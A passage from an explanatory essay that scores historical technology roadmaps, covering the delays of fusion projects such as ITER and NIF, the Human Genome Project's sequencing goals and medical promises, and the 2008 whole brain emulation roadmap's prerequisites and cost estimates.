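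In 1982 a German team working on the ASDEX tokamak accidentally discovered conditions in which the plasma held its heat and particles much better. ITER's designers later made this high-confinement mode, or H-mode, their standard way of running. In 1986 the TFTR team doubled its confinement time after cleaning the vessel unusually thoroughly. IFP reports that physicists could not explain H-mode at the time, and that Japan's large tokamak, JT-60, could not reach it until engineers rebuilt the machine.

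If the 1976 plan had been fully funded, officials would have chosen the ignition machine in 1979, before the disappointing results of 1981 and the discovery of H-mode in 1982. They would probably have built it for a plasma that behaved better than real ones do. Engineers might have adapted it to H-mode afterwards, but a machine that started in 1985 would have been unlikely to reach ignition that year.

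TFTR is a fairer test of how long the learning took, because it was funded. In the early 1970s, its backers wanted breakeven within about ten years. In 1994 its team produced more than 10 megawatts of fusion power, but at a gain of only about 0.3. The European machine JET reached about 0.65 in 1997.

American budgets don't fully explain the missed dates. The 1976 planners estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort, and Europe and Japan kept their large tokamaks running after the American cuts. Neither Europe nor Japan reached a burning plasma, although they too were waiting for a larger machine, which they had agreed to build together.

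### ITER and the 33 milestones

ITER, now under construction in the south of France, is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power at Q = 10, meaning ten times the power used to heat the plasma. An earlier design, from 1997, would have produced three times as much fusion power and reached ignition, where the plasma keeps itself hot without outside heating, but the partners found its $10 billion price too high.

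ITER's opening has stayed about ten years away for more than a quarter of a century.

| Year of the estimate | Expected start | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2008 | 11 |
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

At first, ITER seemed to be keeping to its 2016 schedule. The National Academies' *Final Report of the Committee on a Strategic Plan* (2019) noted that ITER's managers had met all 33 milestones scheduled since January 2016 and were on course for a first plasma in 2025. The committee cited this as a measure of the new schedule's reliability, but it also allowed for a slower case, with first plasma in 2028.

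Pietro Barabaschi, who became ITER's director general in 2022, said it had been clear since 2020 that the 2025 date could not be met. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists the causes of the delay. The pandemic delayed suppliers and quality checks, workers found cracks in cooling pipes, and in early 2022 the French nuclear regulator stopped assembly over concerns about radiation shielding.

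The most serious fault was in the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma. The vessel arrives in nine sectors, which workers must weld together on site. According to a presentation by Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, crews lowered the first sector into the pit in May 2022, but engineers decided that welding the sectors in place would be too difficult because their edges were not quite the right shape. Chlorine compounds had also corroded the pipes that cool the thermal shields, the panels that keep heat away from the cold magnets. According to ITER, repairing one sector meant turning over a 440-tonne component, and seven of the nine sets of vessel shields went to India for repair.

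The 33 milestones showed that people were finishing scheduled tasks on time, but not that the finished parts would fit together, which the whole project depended on. Some parts also would not be ready in time. ITER (2024) acknowledged that the divertor, which removes heat and waste from the plasma, and the blocks that shield the vessel could not have been ready for assembly before 2025.

First plasma, planned for 2025, was a weak milestone. In the slides for *The ITER Project*, Barabaschi (2024) notes that the test would have used only 1/150 of the full plasma current, which was not due until 2032–33. Under the new schedule, ITER skips that test and begins research in 2034 with a more complete machine. It should reach full magnetic energy in 2036, about three years later than before, and begin deuterium–tritium operation in 2039 instead of 2035. Deuterium–tritium operation is the work that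 matters for a power plant, so the relevant delay is closer to four years than nine. Engineers have also replaced the planned beryllium lining with tungsten, which Nuclear Engineering International reports will cost more at first but should last longer. In a conference paper, Barabaschi (2025) reported that repairs were going to plan.

The main cause of this delay was the difficulty of making huge, precise parts in factories on several continents, a task the 1976 planners had not listed as a separate element. Neither a shortage of money nor unexpected plasma behavior explains most of the delay, though money played some part. The National Academies found the American contribution of $132 million for 2019 well short of the about $250 million a year that ITER needed.

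### The National Ignition Facility

The American laser fusion budget rose from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999, while magnetic fusion was shrinking. The laser budget grew because the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore serves mainly to study nuclear weapons without test explosions.

In one type of laser fusion, lasers heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a fuel capsule, and the recoil drives the fuel inwards. In the late 1960s, idealised calculations suggested that a 1-kilojoule laser pulse could achieve breakeven. By the mid-1980s, experiments had shown that uneven light and unstable plasma badly spoiled the compression, and physicists had raised their estimate to the megajoule range, about a thousand times higher.

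Before construction of NIF began in 1997, physicists had already identified uneven compression and instabilities as the main obstacles. They believed that a large enough laser and good computer models would overcome them. Builders finished NIF in 2009, seven years late and at about twice the planned cost. Meade's slides from that year show an expected gain of 10 to 20. The ignition campaign ended in September 2012 without achieving ignition.

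The named obstacles were real, but the physicists had underestimated them. The thin membrane that held the capsule in place and the tube through which workers filled it also disturbed the implosion more than expected. Researchers spent the next decade making smoother capsules, adjusting the balance between the beams and raising the laser energy. In December 2022 they got about 3 megajoules of fusion energy from 2 megajoules of laser light, which laser physicists call ignition.

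The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science & Technology Roadmap*, from October 2025, reports eight ignitions at NIF and a record yield of 8.6 megajoules from a 2.08-megajoule laser pulse. That is a gain of about 4, still below the range expected in 2009, and it excludes the electricity the laser consumes. NIF's laser is far less efficient than the 10% that the department hopes developers will exceed, and even a 10% efficient laser would need about 21 megajoules of electricity to deliver that pulse.

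### Magnets from another field

In 1986 researchers at IBM discovered materials that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. Manufacturers spent decades turning them into flexible tape, mainly for power cables and other electrical equipment. The tape also keeps working in very strong magnetic fields, the property that matters for fusion.

Fusion power per cubic metre rises with β²B⁴, where B is the magnetic field and β is the plasma's pressure relative to the field's. Doubling the field at the same β gives 16 times the power. ITER has a field of 5.3 tesla at the centre of its plasma. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a tokamak designed for about 12 tesla. At the same β, that would give nearly 30 times ITER's power per cubic metre, so the company can aim for a burning plasma in a much smaller machine.

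The 1976 planners listed superconducting magnets, but they expected to reach ignition by building bigger machines. In 2019 the National Academies recommended testing large magnets made with new superconducting materials. Commonwealth carried out such a test in 2021. IFP reports that the company then raised $1.8 billion.

Stronger magnets make confinement easier and allow smaller machines, but a smaller machine has less wall to absorb its heat. The Energy Department expects the exhaust surfaces of compact plants to face 10 to 20 megawatts per square metre continuously, with much higher spikes. Engineers must also show that the new tape in the magnets can withstand years of neutron bombardment. Heat and neutron damage may hold back compact machines as size and cost held back ITER-sized ones.

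### The lists of 1976 and 2025

The department's 2025 list of challenges closely resembles the one from 1976.

| Requirement | Plan in 1976 (Logic III) | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Burning plasma | Ignition test machine in 1985 | Only with lasers; SPARC and ITER are to attempt it with magnets |
| Neutron source for testing materials | High-intensity source in 1981 | Prototype source 5–10 years away |
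| Tritium-breeding blanket | Engineering test reactor in 1988 | Nobody has built and validated one |
| Tritium processing | Test facility, with funding from 1979 | Nobody has run the full loop at a plant's pace |
| Remote maintenance | Listed, with tests before the demonstration plant | Unproven at a plant's pace |

The neutron source is the clearest case of a lack of money causing a lack of knowledge. The 1976 planners estimated that the high-intensity source would cost $25.4 million, about a ninth of the cost of TFTR. It did not depend on a breakthrough in confinement, since it would have made its neutrons by firing a beam of tritium into deuterium gas. Officials put off the experiment, whose results take years to collect, and the department now calls neutron damage one of the largest limits on fusion's cost and safety.

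In October 2025 the department put private American investment at more than $9 billion. It was leaving work on burning plasma largely to companies and planned to concentrate public money on materials, fuel and blankets. SPARC was still under construction, and the department expected it to start within two to three years and to pass Q = 5 only later. The department also listed several other private machines for the late 2020s, including Helion's Polaris and Type One's stellarator, a device related to the tokamak but twisted in shape. According to IFP, no private company had reached breakeven as of 2024.

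### Scoring the fusion plans

The 1976 list of requirements has held up well. Nobody has yet shown that a deuterium–tritium plant could do without any of the main items on it. Some companies hope to avoid the need for a tritium blanket by using other fuels, but these require much higher temperatures. Stronger magnets may make it possible to achieve a burning plasma without the very large machine the planners chose for that purpose. The list's most important omission was the difficulty of manufacturing and assembling parts on ITER's scale.

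The main obstacle to fusion changed over time. From the early 1980s to the mid-2000s it was money, because researchers had designs for a larger magnetic machine but no government would pay to build it. Once the partners had paid for ITER, the main obstacle was manufacturing. NIF had plenty of money, but overcoming problems with the physics of compression took ten years longer than planned. That delay is the best evidence that the 1976 dates would have slipped even with full funding, though it is indirect because lasers and tokamaks fail in different ways.

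Congress never provided the budgets for Logics II to V, so their dates remain untested. Under Logic I, the forecast that did apply, a plant might never appear. IFP finds that American funding since the 1980s has stayed below even that level, and so far the forecast has held. The dates for NIF and ITER deserve harsher judgment because both projects were under way with most of their money committed. For ITER, simply adding ten years to the current date would have been as inaccurate as the official schedule, because it would have given the same dates.

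The 2025 roadmap will be harder to score than the 1976 plan in one respect. The department gives time ranges for its goals but does not commit to any level of funding. If it misses those ranges, nobody will have planned spending figures to compare with what Congress paid.

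## Did the genome plans need the breakthroughs they asked for?

Genome planners received most of the money they asked for, so their plans are a better test than the fusion plans of whether the listed breakthroughs were necessary. By 2003, two years ahead of plan, scientists had sequenced nearly all the parts of the human genome that contain genes, using an improved version of a method from 1977. The planners had doubted that this method could become cheap enough. They had also hoped for large medical benefits, which have come much more slowly because knowing a gene's sequence does not reveal what the gene does or how to treat a patient with a faulty copy.

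### Reading a genome in pieces

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. DNA is a long chain made of four kinds of chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing a genome means working out the order of its bases. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases.

Frederick Sanger's 1977 method starts with many copies of one DNA fragment. A technician lets an enzyme rebuild the fragment base by base and mixes in a few altered A's that halt the process wherever they join the chain. This produces chains of different lengths that all end in A. The technician does the same for C, G and T, then uses an electric field to pull the chains through a gel, where short ones travel faster. If the A chains are 1 and 4 bases long, the G chain 2 and the T chain 3, the sequence begins AGTA.

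In the 1980s one run could read only 250 to 500 bases. Laboratories therefore broke the DNA into pieces, read each one, and used the overlaps to put the pieces in order. In its cost calculations NHGRI, the US government's genome institute, assumes that Sanger machines read each base six times on average to get enough overlap. With reads of about 550 bases, a human genome needs

6 × 3,000,000,000 / 550 ≈ 33 million reads.

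Assembly is much harder because human DNA contains repeats, nearly identical stretches that occur in tens to thousands of places. A read that lies wholly inside one fits equally well in all of them. The planners therefore wanted maps of landmarks along each chromosome, so that laboratories could sequence one known region at a time. A genetic map shows how often parents pass on two landmarks together. Its unit, the centimorgan, is the distance at which two landmarks are separated 1% of the time. A physical map gives distances in bases.

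### What the planners asked for

*Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (National Research Council, 1988) estimated that a skilled worker could sequence at most 100,000 bases a year, at $1 to $2 each. At that rate, the whole genome would take 30,000 person-years. The report recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, starting with maps and better technology and delaying large-scale sequencing until methods had improved. It said the bottleneck was probably subcloning, the preparation of small DNA fragments for sequencing, which nobody had automated. It did not settle whether the solution was to scale up existing prototypes or develop "revolutionary new methods".

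The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) ran the American project. Their 1990 plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance*, put the current cost of sequencing at $2 to $5 per finished base and set a target of $0.50. The planners would not consider sequencing even one whole human chromosome until the cost fell to that level. They were not certain that improving existing methods would be enough, so they also encouraged "entirely new approaches".

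Collins and Galas updated the goals in 1993 in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. They wanted laboratories to be sequencing 50 million bases a year by 1998, and estimated that finishing the project by 2005 would require spending $100 million a year on sequencing technology, starting immediately. They asked for both "evolutionary" improvements to gels and "revolutionary" technology based on new principles. In October 1998, a third plan moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003, although scientists had sequenced only about 6% of the genome.

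The table sets the main goals beside the results.

| Goal | Set in | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map with landmarks 2–5 centimorgans apart | 1990 | 1995 | 1 centimorgan apart, September 1994 |
| Physical map with a landmark every 100,000 bases (about 30,000 landmarks) | 1990 | 1995 | 52,000 landmarks, October 1998 |
| Cost of $0.50 per finished base | 1990 | 1995 | About $0.50 at large centres in 1998 |
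| 600 research trainees a year | 1990 | 1995 | Dropped in 1993 as unattainable |
| 80 million bases sequenced, all species | 1993 | 1998 | 291 million, October 1998 |
| 500 million bases a year at $0.25 each | 1998 | 2003 | About 1,400 million at $0.09, November 2002 |
| Map of 100,000 single-base differences between people | 1998 | 2003 | 3.7 million, February 2003 |
| Human genome sequence | 1988 | About 2005 | April 2003, for about 99% of the regions that contain genes |

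Most of the later results come from *The Human Genome Project* (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, 2003), a retrospective by three of the project's leaders. NHGRI (2003) announced at completion that the project had met or surpassed all its goals, which is true only of the goals as later planners revised them. The physical map and sequencing at $0.50 per base both came about three years after the dates set in 1990.

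The budget assumptions were fairly accurate. Congress provided $171 million in 1993, less than the $219 million the planners had projected they would need, but the whole American programme cost about $2.7 billion instead of $3 billion.

### An old method, heavily improved

The laboratories that finished the genome in 2003 were still using Sanger's chemistry. Between 1990 and 2002 they cut the cost of a finished base by a factor of 20 to 55. Mass spectrometry and atomic-scale microscopes, two of the new approaches the 1990 planners wanted to explore, contributed little to the sequence.

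Collins and colleagues credit a series of smaller advances. Laboratories automated the preparation of DNA, which supports the National Research Council's guess about the bottleneck. Chemists improved the enzymes and dyes. Programmers wrote software that assembled the reads, and other software that read the bases and estimated the chance of error in each, so people had less checking to do. Capillary machines, which used thin tubes instead of flat gels, needed much less attention from staff, although the first ones worked badly for several months in 1999. By January 2000, the project's 20 centres were together sequencing 1,000 bases a second, about as many as a well-equipped laboratory of the mid-1980s produced in a day. At that rate, reading 3 billion bases once takes 35 days.

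Whether the capillary machines were the breakthrough the planners had asked for depends on how they are classified. NIH and DOE had listed capillary gels among the entirely new approaches, so they could claim to have been right. But the machines sorted chains by length, as gels always had, so they were evolutionary by the 1993 definition. That definition is more useful because it separates a better instrument from a new way of reading DNA. Collins and Galas were therefore wrong to think the project needed both kinds of technology, though funding both was sensible when nobody knew which would work.

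The project did need a new method to reach the National Research Council's ultimate goal, the complete sequence. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repeats that short reads could not resolve. An international group published the first gap-free human genome in 2022, using two newer methods that read many thousands of bases at a time. Scientists therefore reached the council's goal about 17 years late.

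### What Celera changed

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the maker of the new capillary machines launched Celera Genomics, which planned to sequence the human genome first and sell access to the data. The public project broke up one mapped region of the genome at a time. Celera planned to skip most of the mapping, break up the whole genome at once, and read both ends of fragments of known length. The approximate distance between the two reads in each pair would help the computer assemble the sequence across repeated stretches of DNA.

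Celera and the public project both published drafts of the human genome in February 2001. Celera had combined its own reads with the public project's data, so scientists on the public side argued that its draft did not show the maps were unnecessary. Celera's scientists disagreed. Better evidence came in 2002, when a public consortium published a draft mouse genome assembled from reads of the whole genome, using maps mainly to place the assembled pieces. NHGRI still considers the human maps to have been essential at the time. Maps were a prerequisite for the first accurate mammal genome, but they became less important as software improved and scientists had a finished genome for comparison.

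Celera had a clearer effect on the schedule. In February 1999 less than 15% of the genome was done, and the public project planned to finish a draft by the end of 2001. Collins proposed bringing the draft forward by 18 months, to spring 2000. The centres would have to increase output about tenfold in a few months, though earlier attempts to more than double or triple it in a year had nearly always failed. They achieved the increase. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's study of the project describes the truce under which Venter and Collins shared the credit at a White House ceremony in June 2000.

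Collins and colleagues note that some laboratory heads had been calling for a faster pace since the mid-1990s, and that researchers had begun to see how useful a rough draft would be. But Collins and colleagues led the rival project and had reason to play down Celera's influence. The timing suggests that competition accounts for much of the 18 months. Competition explains less about whether the work was possible, since the necessary machines and software existed by early 1999.

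### The $1,000 genome

In 2004, sequencing a mammal's genome still cost $10 million to $50 million. NHGRI's *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004), a call for grant applications, set a target of $100,000 within five years. A parallel programme aimed for $1,000 in about ten years. The call reported that most specialists expected the cost of sequencing with capillary machines to fall no lower than about $5 million per genome, so both targets required a new method.

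The officials had two main candidates for cheaper sequencing. They expected the first, sequencing by extension, to cut the cost 100-fold. In this method, a machine fixes huge numbers of DNA fragments to a surface and builds a matching strand on each, one base at a time, while a detector records which base has joined. They looked to nanopores, or something equally radical, for a 10,000-fold reduction. Nanopores are holes about 2 nanometres wide that distinguish the bases of a single DNA molecule as it passes through.

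NHGRI awarded the first $38 million in October 2004 (NHGRI 2004). Most of the money for the $100,000 target went to sequencing by extension, including $7 million to the company 454 Life Sciences. Projects on nanopores and similar devices received most of the money for the $1,000 target.

The institute's later cost estimates show what happened. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which repackages the institute's data, gives the figures for 2008 and 2022.

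| Date | Estimated cost of a human genome |
|---|---|
| 2003 | $50 million |
| 2006 | $14 million |
| January 2008 | $3 million |
| Late 2009 | Less than $100,000 |
| Mid-2015 | Just over $4,000 |
| Late 2015 | Less than $1,500 |
| 2019 | Less than $1,000 |
| 2022 | About $500 |

Sequencing costs began to fall steeply in January 2008, when the institute's sequencing centres switched to the new machines. The cost of sequencing a genome fell to $100,000 on schedule. It fell to $1,000 about five years late by the institute's figures, though the manufacturer Illumina was already advertising that price in January 2014 to laboratories that bought ten of its machines.

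The officials were right that a new method was necessary, but nanopores, which they had considered a prerequisite, turned out not to be needed. Sequencing by extension, which they had expected to cut costs 100-fold, eventually achieved the 10,000-fold cut. The dominant version came from Solexa, a British company that was not among the first grant winners and that Illumina bought in 2007. Nanopore sequencing was instead one of the two methods used to produce the gap-free genome of 2022.

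The goal had also become easier. In 2004 officials wanted a $1,000 genome that a computer could assemble from scratch. The later figures are for resequencing, in which the computer lines up short reads against the existing human sequence.

The estimates also cover only staff, chemicals, machines and the first stage of data processing. According to NHGRI, they exclude quality control, assembling or lining up the reads, finding where a person's DNA differs from the reference, and interpreting those differences, all of which a doctor needs. Economists who added up every step at one British laboratory in the late 2010s got a total of about £7,000 for a patient with a rare disease and two relatives. Per genome, that is more than twice the institute's figure.

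### John's visit to the doctor

In a 1999 lecture, Francis Collins, then head of the genome institute, described how medicine might work in 2010. John, an imaginary 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes genetic tests. They put his risk at six times the average for lung cancer, four times for colon cancer and two and a half times for heart disease. His doctor prescribes a drug that suits his genes and plans yearly colonoscopies from age 45. John gives up smoking because of the lung cancer result.

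By 2010 John could have bought a genetic test by post, but it would have told him little. Researchers had compared the DNA of thousands of patients and healthy people and found hundreds of common differences that affect the risk of disease. Most raised the risk by well under 50%. The best-known one for heart disease raises it by about 30% per copy. That year Nina Paynter and colleagues at Harvard combined 101 such differences into a score and tested it on more than 19,000 American women followed for about 12 years. The score did not improve on the usual risk factors, such as cholesterol and blood pressure, though asking about family history still helped.

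John would probably also have kept smoking after learning his genetic risks. In 2016 Gareth Hollands and colleagues at Cambridge pooled 18 studies in which people learned their genetic risk of a disease, and found no sign that this changed how much they smoked, ate or exercised. Collins acknowledged in 2010 that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

For common diseases, the main obstacle was finding out what the genetic differences do. About nine in ten lie outside the stretches of DNA that code for proteins. Researchers have to work out which gene each one affects, in which cells, and whether a drug that acts on that gene would help. In 1988, the National Research Council had already agreed with critics that the functions of most genes would probably stay unknown for decades after the sequence was complete. It left the work of finding them to ordinary research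 grants, outside the sequencing plan. The medical benefits that people used to justify the plan depended on that work.

For diseases with a single known cause, the obstacle was treatment. Scientists identified the faulty protein behind sickle cell disease in 1949 and the exact change in it by 1957, but regulators did not approve a gene-editing treatment for the disease until 2023. Researchers found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, but the discovery did not lead to a drug combination suitable for about 90% of patients until 2019. Cheaper sequencing would have done little to shorten either wait.

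### The plans of 2011 and 2020

The institute's planners became more cautious. In 2011 Eric Green, its director, and Mark Guyer set out five stages: understanding the structure of genomes, understanding their biology, understanding the biology of disease, improving medicine, and making health care more effective. These stages included the biological research that Collins had skipped in John's story. Green and Guyer expected most of the progress in health care to come after 2020, and so far that looks right.

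In 2020 Green and colleagues published ten deliberately bold predictions for 2030.

| Prediction for 2030 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Any research laboratory can easily sequence and analyse a complete genome | Partly met: gap-free genomes are possible but still take specialist work |
| Scientists know what every human gene does | Behind: thousands of genes remain poorly understood |
| Models of how DNA affects traits routinely include gene activity | Well advanced: Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome (2025) predicts how a change in DNA alters it |
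| Genetics research no longer relies on racial categories | Partly met: an expert panel recommended this in 2023, and practice varies |
| School science fairs feature studies of millions of genomes | Behind: the big research collections hold hundreds of thousands and restrict access |
| Genomic tests are as routine as blood counts | Behind: common mainly in cancer, pregnancy and rare disease |
| Doctors no longer meet variants of unknown importance | Behind: these are the largest group in ClinVar, the main public database |
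| People can keep their own genome on a smartphone | Technically possible, but few people have had their genome sequenced |
| People of all ancestries benefit equally | Behind: most of the data still comes from people of European ancestry |
| Curative treatments that alter genes exist for dozens of diseases | Partly met: about a dozen inherited diseases had an approved gene therapy by the end of 2025, and few are proven cures |

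Research tools have progressed faster than patient care. AI models may speed up the interpretation of variants, but a new treatment must still go through trials.

### The benefits that did arrive

Defenders of the project reply that medicine is slow but the benefits are real. The evidence supports the claim of benefits for several groups of patients.

Since 2011 laboratories have been able to screen for Down's syndrome by sequencing fragments of DNA in a pregnant woman's blood. The test detects about 99% of cases, and many women no longer need a needle in the womb. Sequencing can also end long searches for a diagnosis. In an English pilot study of about 2,200 families with rare diseases, published in 2021, doctors found the cause for a quarter of the patients, and a quarter of those diagnoses immediately affected care.

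Genetic evidence also helps drug companies choose targets. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to approval if genetic evidence linked its target to the disease. For example, studies of whole genomes in 2007 and 2008 pointed to a gene that switches off the form of haemoglobin people have before birth. The sickle cell treatment disables that switch in blood-forming cells. In the main trial, 29 of the 30 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

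Parts of John's story have come true too, some years late. In 2018 researchers combined millions of small genetic effects into a score that identified 8% of people as having at least three times the usual risk of heart disease. In a European trial published in 2023, patients whose doctors adjusted prescriptions based on a test of 12 genes had about 30% lower odds of a serious side effect. Neither kind of testing has become routine in most countries.

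### Separate scores for sequencing and medicine

The sequencing plans did well. Cheaper sequencing was necessary and probably the main bottleneck, since a draft genome followed within two years of the large centres reaching $0.50 a base. The project also needed the maps at first. Scientists produced the sequence announced in 2003 without a revolutionary method, but they needed one for the gap-free genome and for cheap personal genomes. The project finished two years early, helped by steady funding, a rival, and a definition of "finished" that allowed for gaps.

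The medical forecasts did badly until 2011. Collins gave a date for John's visit but didn't list what had to happen first, and he assumed that a few genes with large effects would explain common diseases. Between 2004 and 2019 the price of a genome fell at least 10,000-fold, while the number of new treatments rose far less. Price did hold back the use of sequencing to diagnose rare diseases. That use spread through hospitals within a few years of the new machines arriving.

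## What has become of the prerequisites for whole brain emulation?

In 2008, two Oxford researchers published a roadmap for copying a brain in software. Mapping how neurons (nerve cells) connect now costs less than a hundredth as much per neuron in the best projects as it did for the first such map, of a worm, in 1986. Yet nobody has convincingly copied even a worm's nervous system, mainly because a map of the connections does not show how each neuron behaves. The researchers listed this problem among their main uncertainties, but in their closing discussion they expected computing power and money to be the limits.

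### Emulation and simulation

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes it from simulation, which matches a system's outward results but does not have to reproduce their internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report no memory of it.

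The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It proposed preserving a dead brain, cutting it into very thin slices and photographing them with electron microscopes. Software would then trace the neurons and their synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another) and turn them into a working model with a simulated body. According to the roadmap, this would require a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of how the whole brain thinks.

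Nobody could test a whole brain emulation in 2008, so Sandberg and Bostrom followed the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who had argued that anyone proposing an untested technology should offer a "falsifiable design". Such a design lists the assumptions that nobody has checked in a laboratory and proposes experiments to reduce the uncertainty. The roadmap's central assumption is scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the brain's workings stop mattering for its behaviour. Programmers can copy an old computer in software without modelling its electrons, because only the bits matter. If brains have no such level, emulation is probably infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed testing this assumption by emulating small pieces of nervous system at several levels of detail and comparing each copy with the original.

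### What the planners listed

The list has three main capabilities, each with several parts.

| Capability | Main parts |
|---|---|
| Scanning | Preserving and handling the tissue; imaging a whole brain finely enough; detecting the properties that affect how it works |
| Translation | Cleaning and aligning the images; tracing neurons; identifying synapses and cell types; estimating how each part responds; writing the model |
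| Simulation | Processors, memory and fast links between processors; a simulated body and surroundings |

How hard the prerequisites are to meet depends on how much detail an emulation needs. The roadmap uses a scale of 11 levels of detail, from crude models of whole mental functions to quantum physics. Most workshop participants expected the required level to be between 4 and 6.

| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second for a human brain | Memory (terabytes) |
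|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking network | Which neurons connect, how strongly, and when each one fires | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5: electrophysiology | Also the electrical state of each small section of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6: metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each section | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 |

The consensus was loose, since level 6 needs ten million times as much processing as level 4. Two participants thought even finer detail, down to the states and positions of proteins, might be necessary at first. Participants agreed more closely on the resolution of the scan, which they thought should be 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

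The first milestones concern methods. Researchers would test their techniques on systems they already understood, settle how much detail an emulation needs, show that they could work out from a scan how the scanned tissue functions, and build an automated pipeline from tissue sample to running model. They would then emulate a small piece of nervous system such as a retina, followed by a worm, an insect or snail, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and a human. The planners expected these later steps to be mainly a matter of scale.

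*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* sorted the technologies by who would pay for them. Sales of computers and games would fund processors, memory and virtual worlds, regardless of progress in brain research. Science budgets and niche markets would support microscopes, image processing and models of neurons, though less reliably. Few people outside emulation had a reason to pay for handling huge amounts of brain tissue, scanning large volumes, or automatically extracting cell types, connections and functional properties from images. The roadmap concluded that these last technologies needed the most support and were the hardest to forecast.

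Sandberg and Bostrom named different limits in different parts of their roadmap. In discussing how the technologies depend on one another, they wrote that no single technology had to come first, but that processing and interpreting images seemed to be more of a bottleneck than the supply of data. At the end of their chapter on images, they called estimating neurons' properties from images the hardest and least understood problem. In the closing discussion, they named computing power and funding for large scanning facilities as the most likely limits on large emulations, and saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately.

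These statements do not quite contradict one another, because the closing discussion assumes that the rest of the research has succeeded. But a funder who read only the conclusion would have spent money on computers and microscopes rather than on that research.

### Cheaper maps

In 2008 a person needed one to two hours to trace the cell membranes in a cubic micrometre of tissue. A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so tracing it by hand would have taken at least 500,000 years of full-time work.

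AI programs now do most of the neuron tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first map of a worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. Researchers have completed several connectomes, or full maps of neurons and synapses, for adult fruit flies. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with some 500 million synapses.

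Even at $100 per neuron, a mouse brain with about 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human brain with about 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Present methods would cost more, because mammalian neurons are larger and branch more. People still have to correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. A single error can attach a long branch to the wrong neuron and misassign all the synapses on it. Zanichelli and colleagues consider proofreading an important bottleneck, especially for mammals, so the 2008 remark about image interpretation was right and still partly holds.

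The planners' forecast for microscopes was also reasonable. A human brain contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ blocks of the size they wanted to scan, and they assumed that only a tenth of them would need imaging at full resolution. They expected microscopes with 1,000 electron beams within ten years, each beam recording a million blocks a second. With 1,000 such microscopes, the imaging would take

1.1 × 10²⁰ / (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds,

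or about three and a half years. The multi-beam microscopes that laboratories use today have fewer than 100 beams, but each beam is faster, so the best machines come within a factor of a few of the hoped-for speed. Nobody has paid for a thousand of them.

Electron microscopes may turn out not to be a prerequisite. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until individual synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also label proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss, and give each neuron a molecular barcode so that software can match its fragments. Zanichelli and colleagues think this method may be cheaper for mammalian brains.

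### Recording from living brains

The 2008 roadmap proposed working mainly from dead tissue and treated experiments on living neurons as supporting research. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues put recording the activity of living brains first among three core capabilities for emulation. Without such recordings, modellers have to guess how the mapped neurons behave and have little to check the finished model against.

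Recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, counting both the number of neurons and how often researchers sample them. With electrodes, researchers can now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred. With dyes that glow when calcium enters an active neuron, they can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex and nearly all the neurons in a larval zebrafish. These dyes are too slow to show every spike, the brief electrical pulse with which most neurons signal. Faster dyes that respond to voltage show spikes, but only in tens of thousands of neurons. No method yet captures every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal.

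Wiring and activity data from the same individual are even harder to get. The MICrONS team recorded tens of thousands of neurons in its mouse before slicing the brain, but such datasets are very rare. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of brains remain severely short of data.

### One row of the computing table

For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time. At level 4, they assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, 1,000 updates a second and 10 calculations per update, which multiplies to 10¹⁹ calculations a second, although their table lists 10¹⁸. For 10¹⁸, they estimated 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at their recent pace, and 2042 if progress followed the slower trend for ordinary computers.

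The roadmap's 2019 date for a $1 million machine is too early by its own formula. The roadmap based its supercomputer trend on Roadrunner, which performed about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 2008 and cost about $100 million. It projected that performance per dollar would rise tenfold every 3.7 years. At that rate, a $100 million machine would be a thousand times faster after about 11 years, in 2019. Cutting the price to $1 million requires a further factor of 100, which takes another 7.4 years and moves the date to about 2026.

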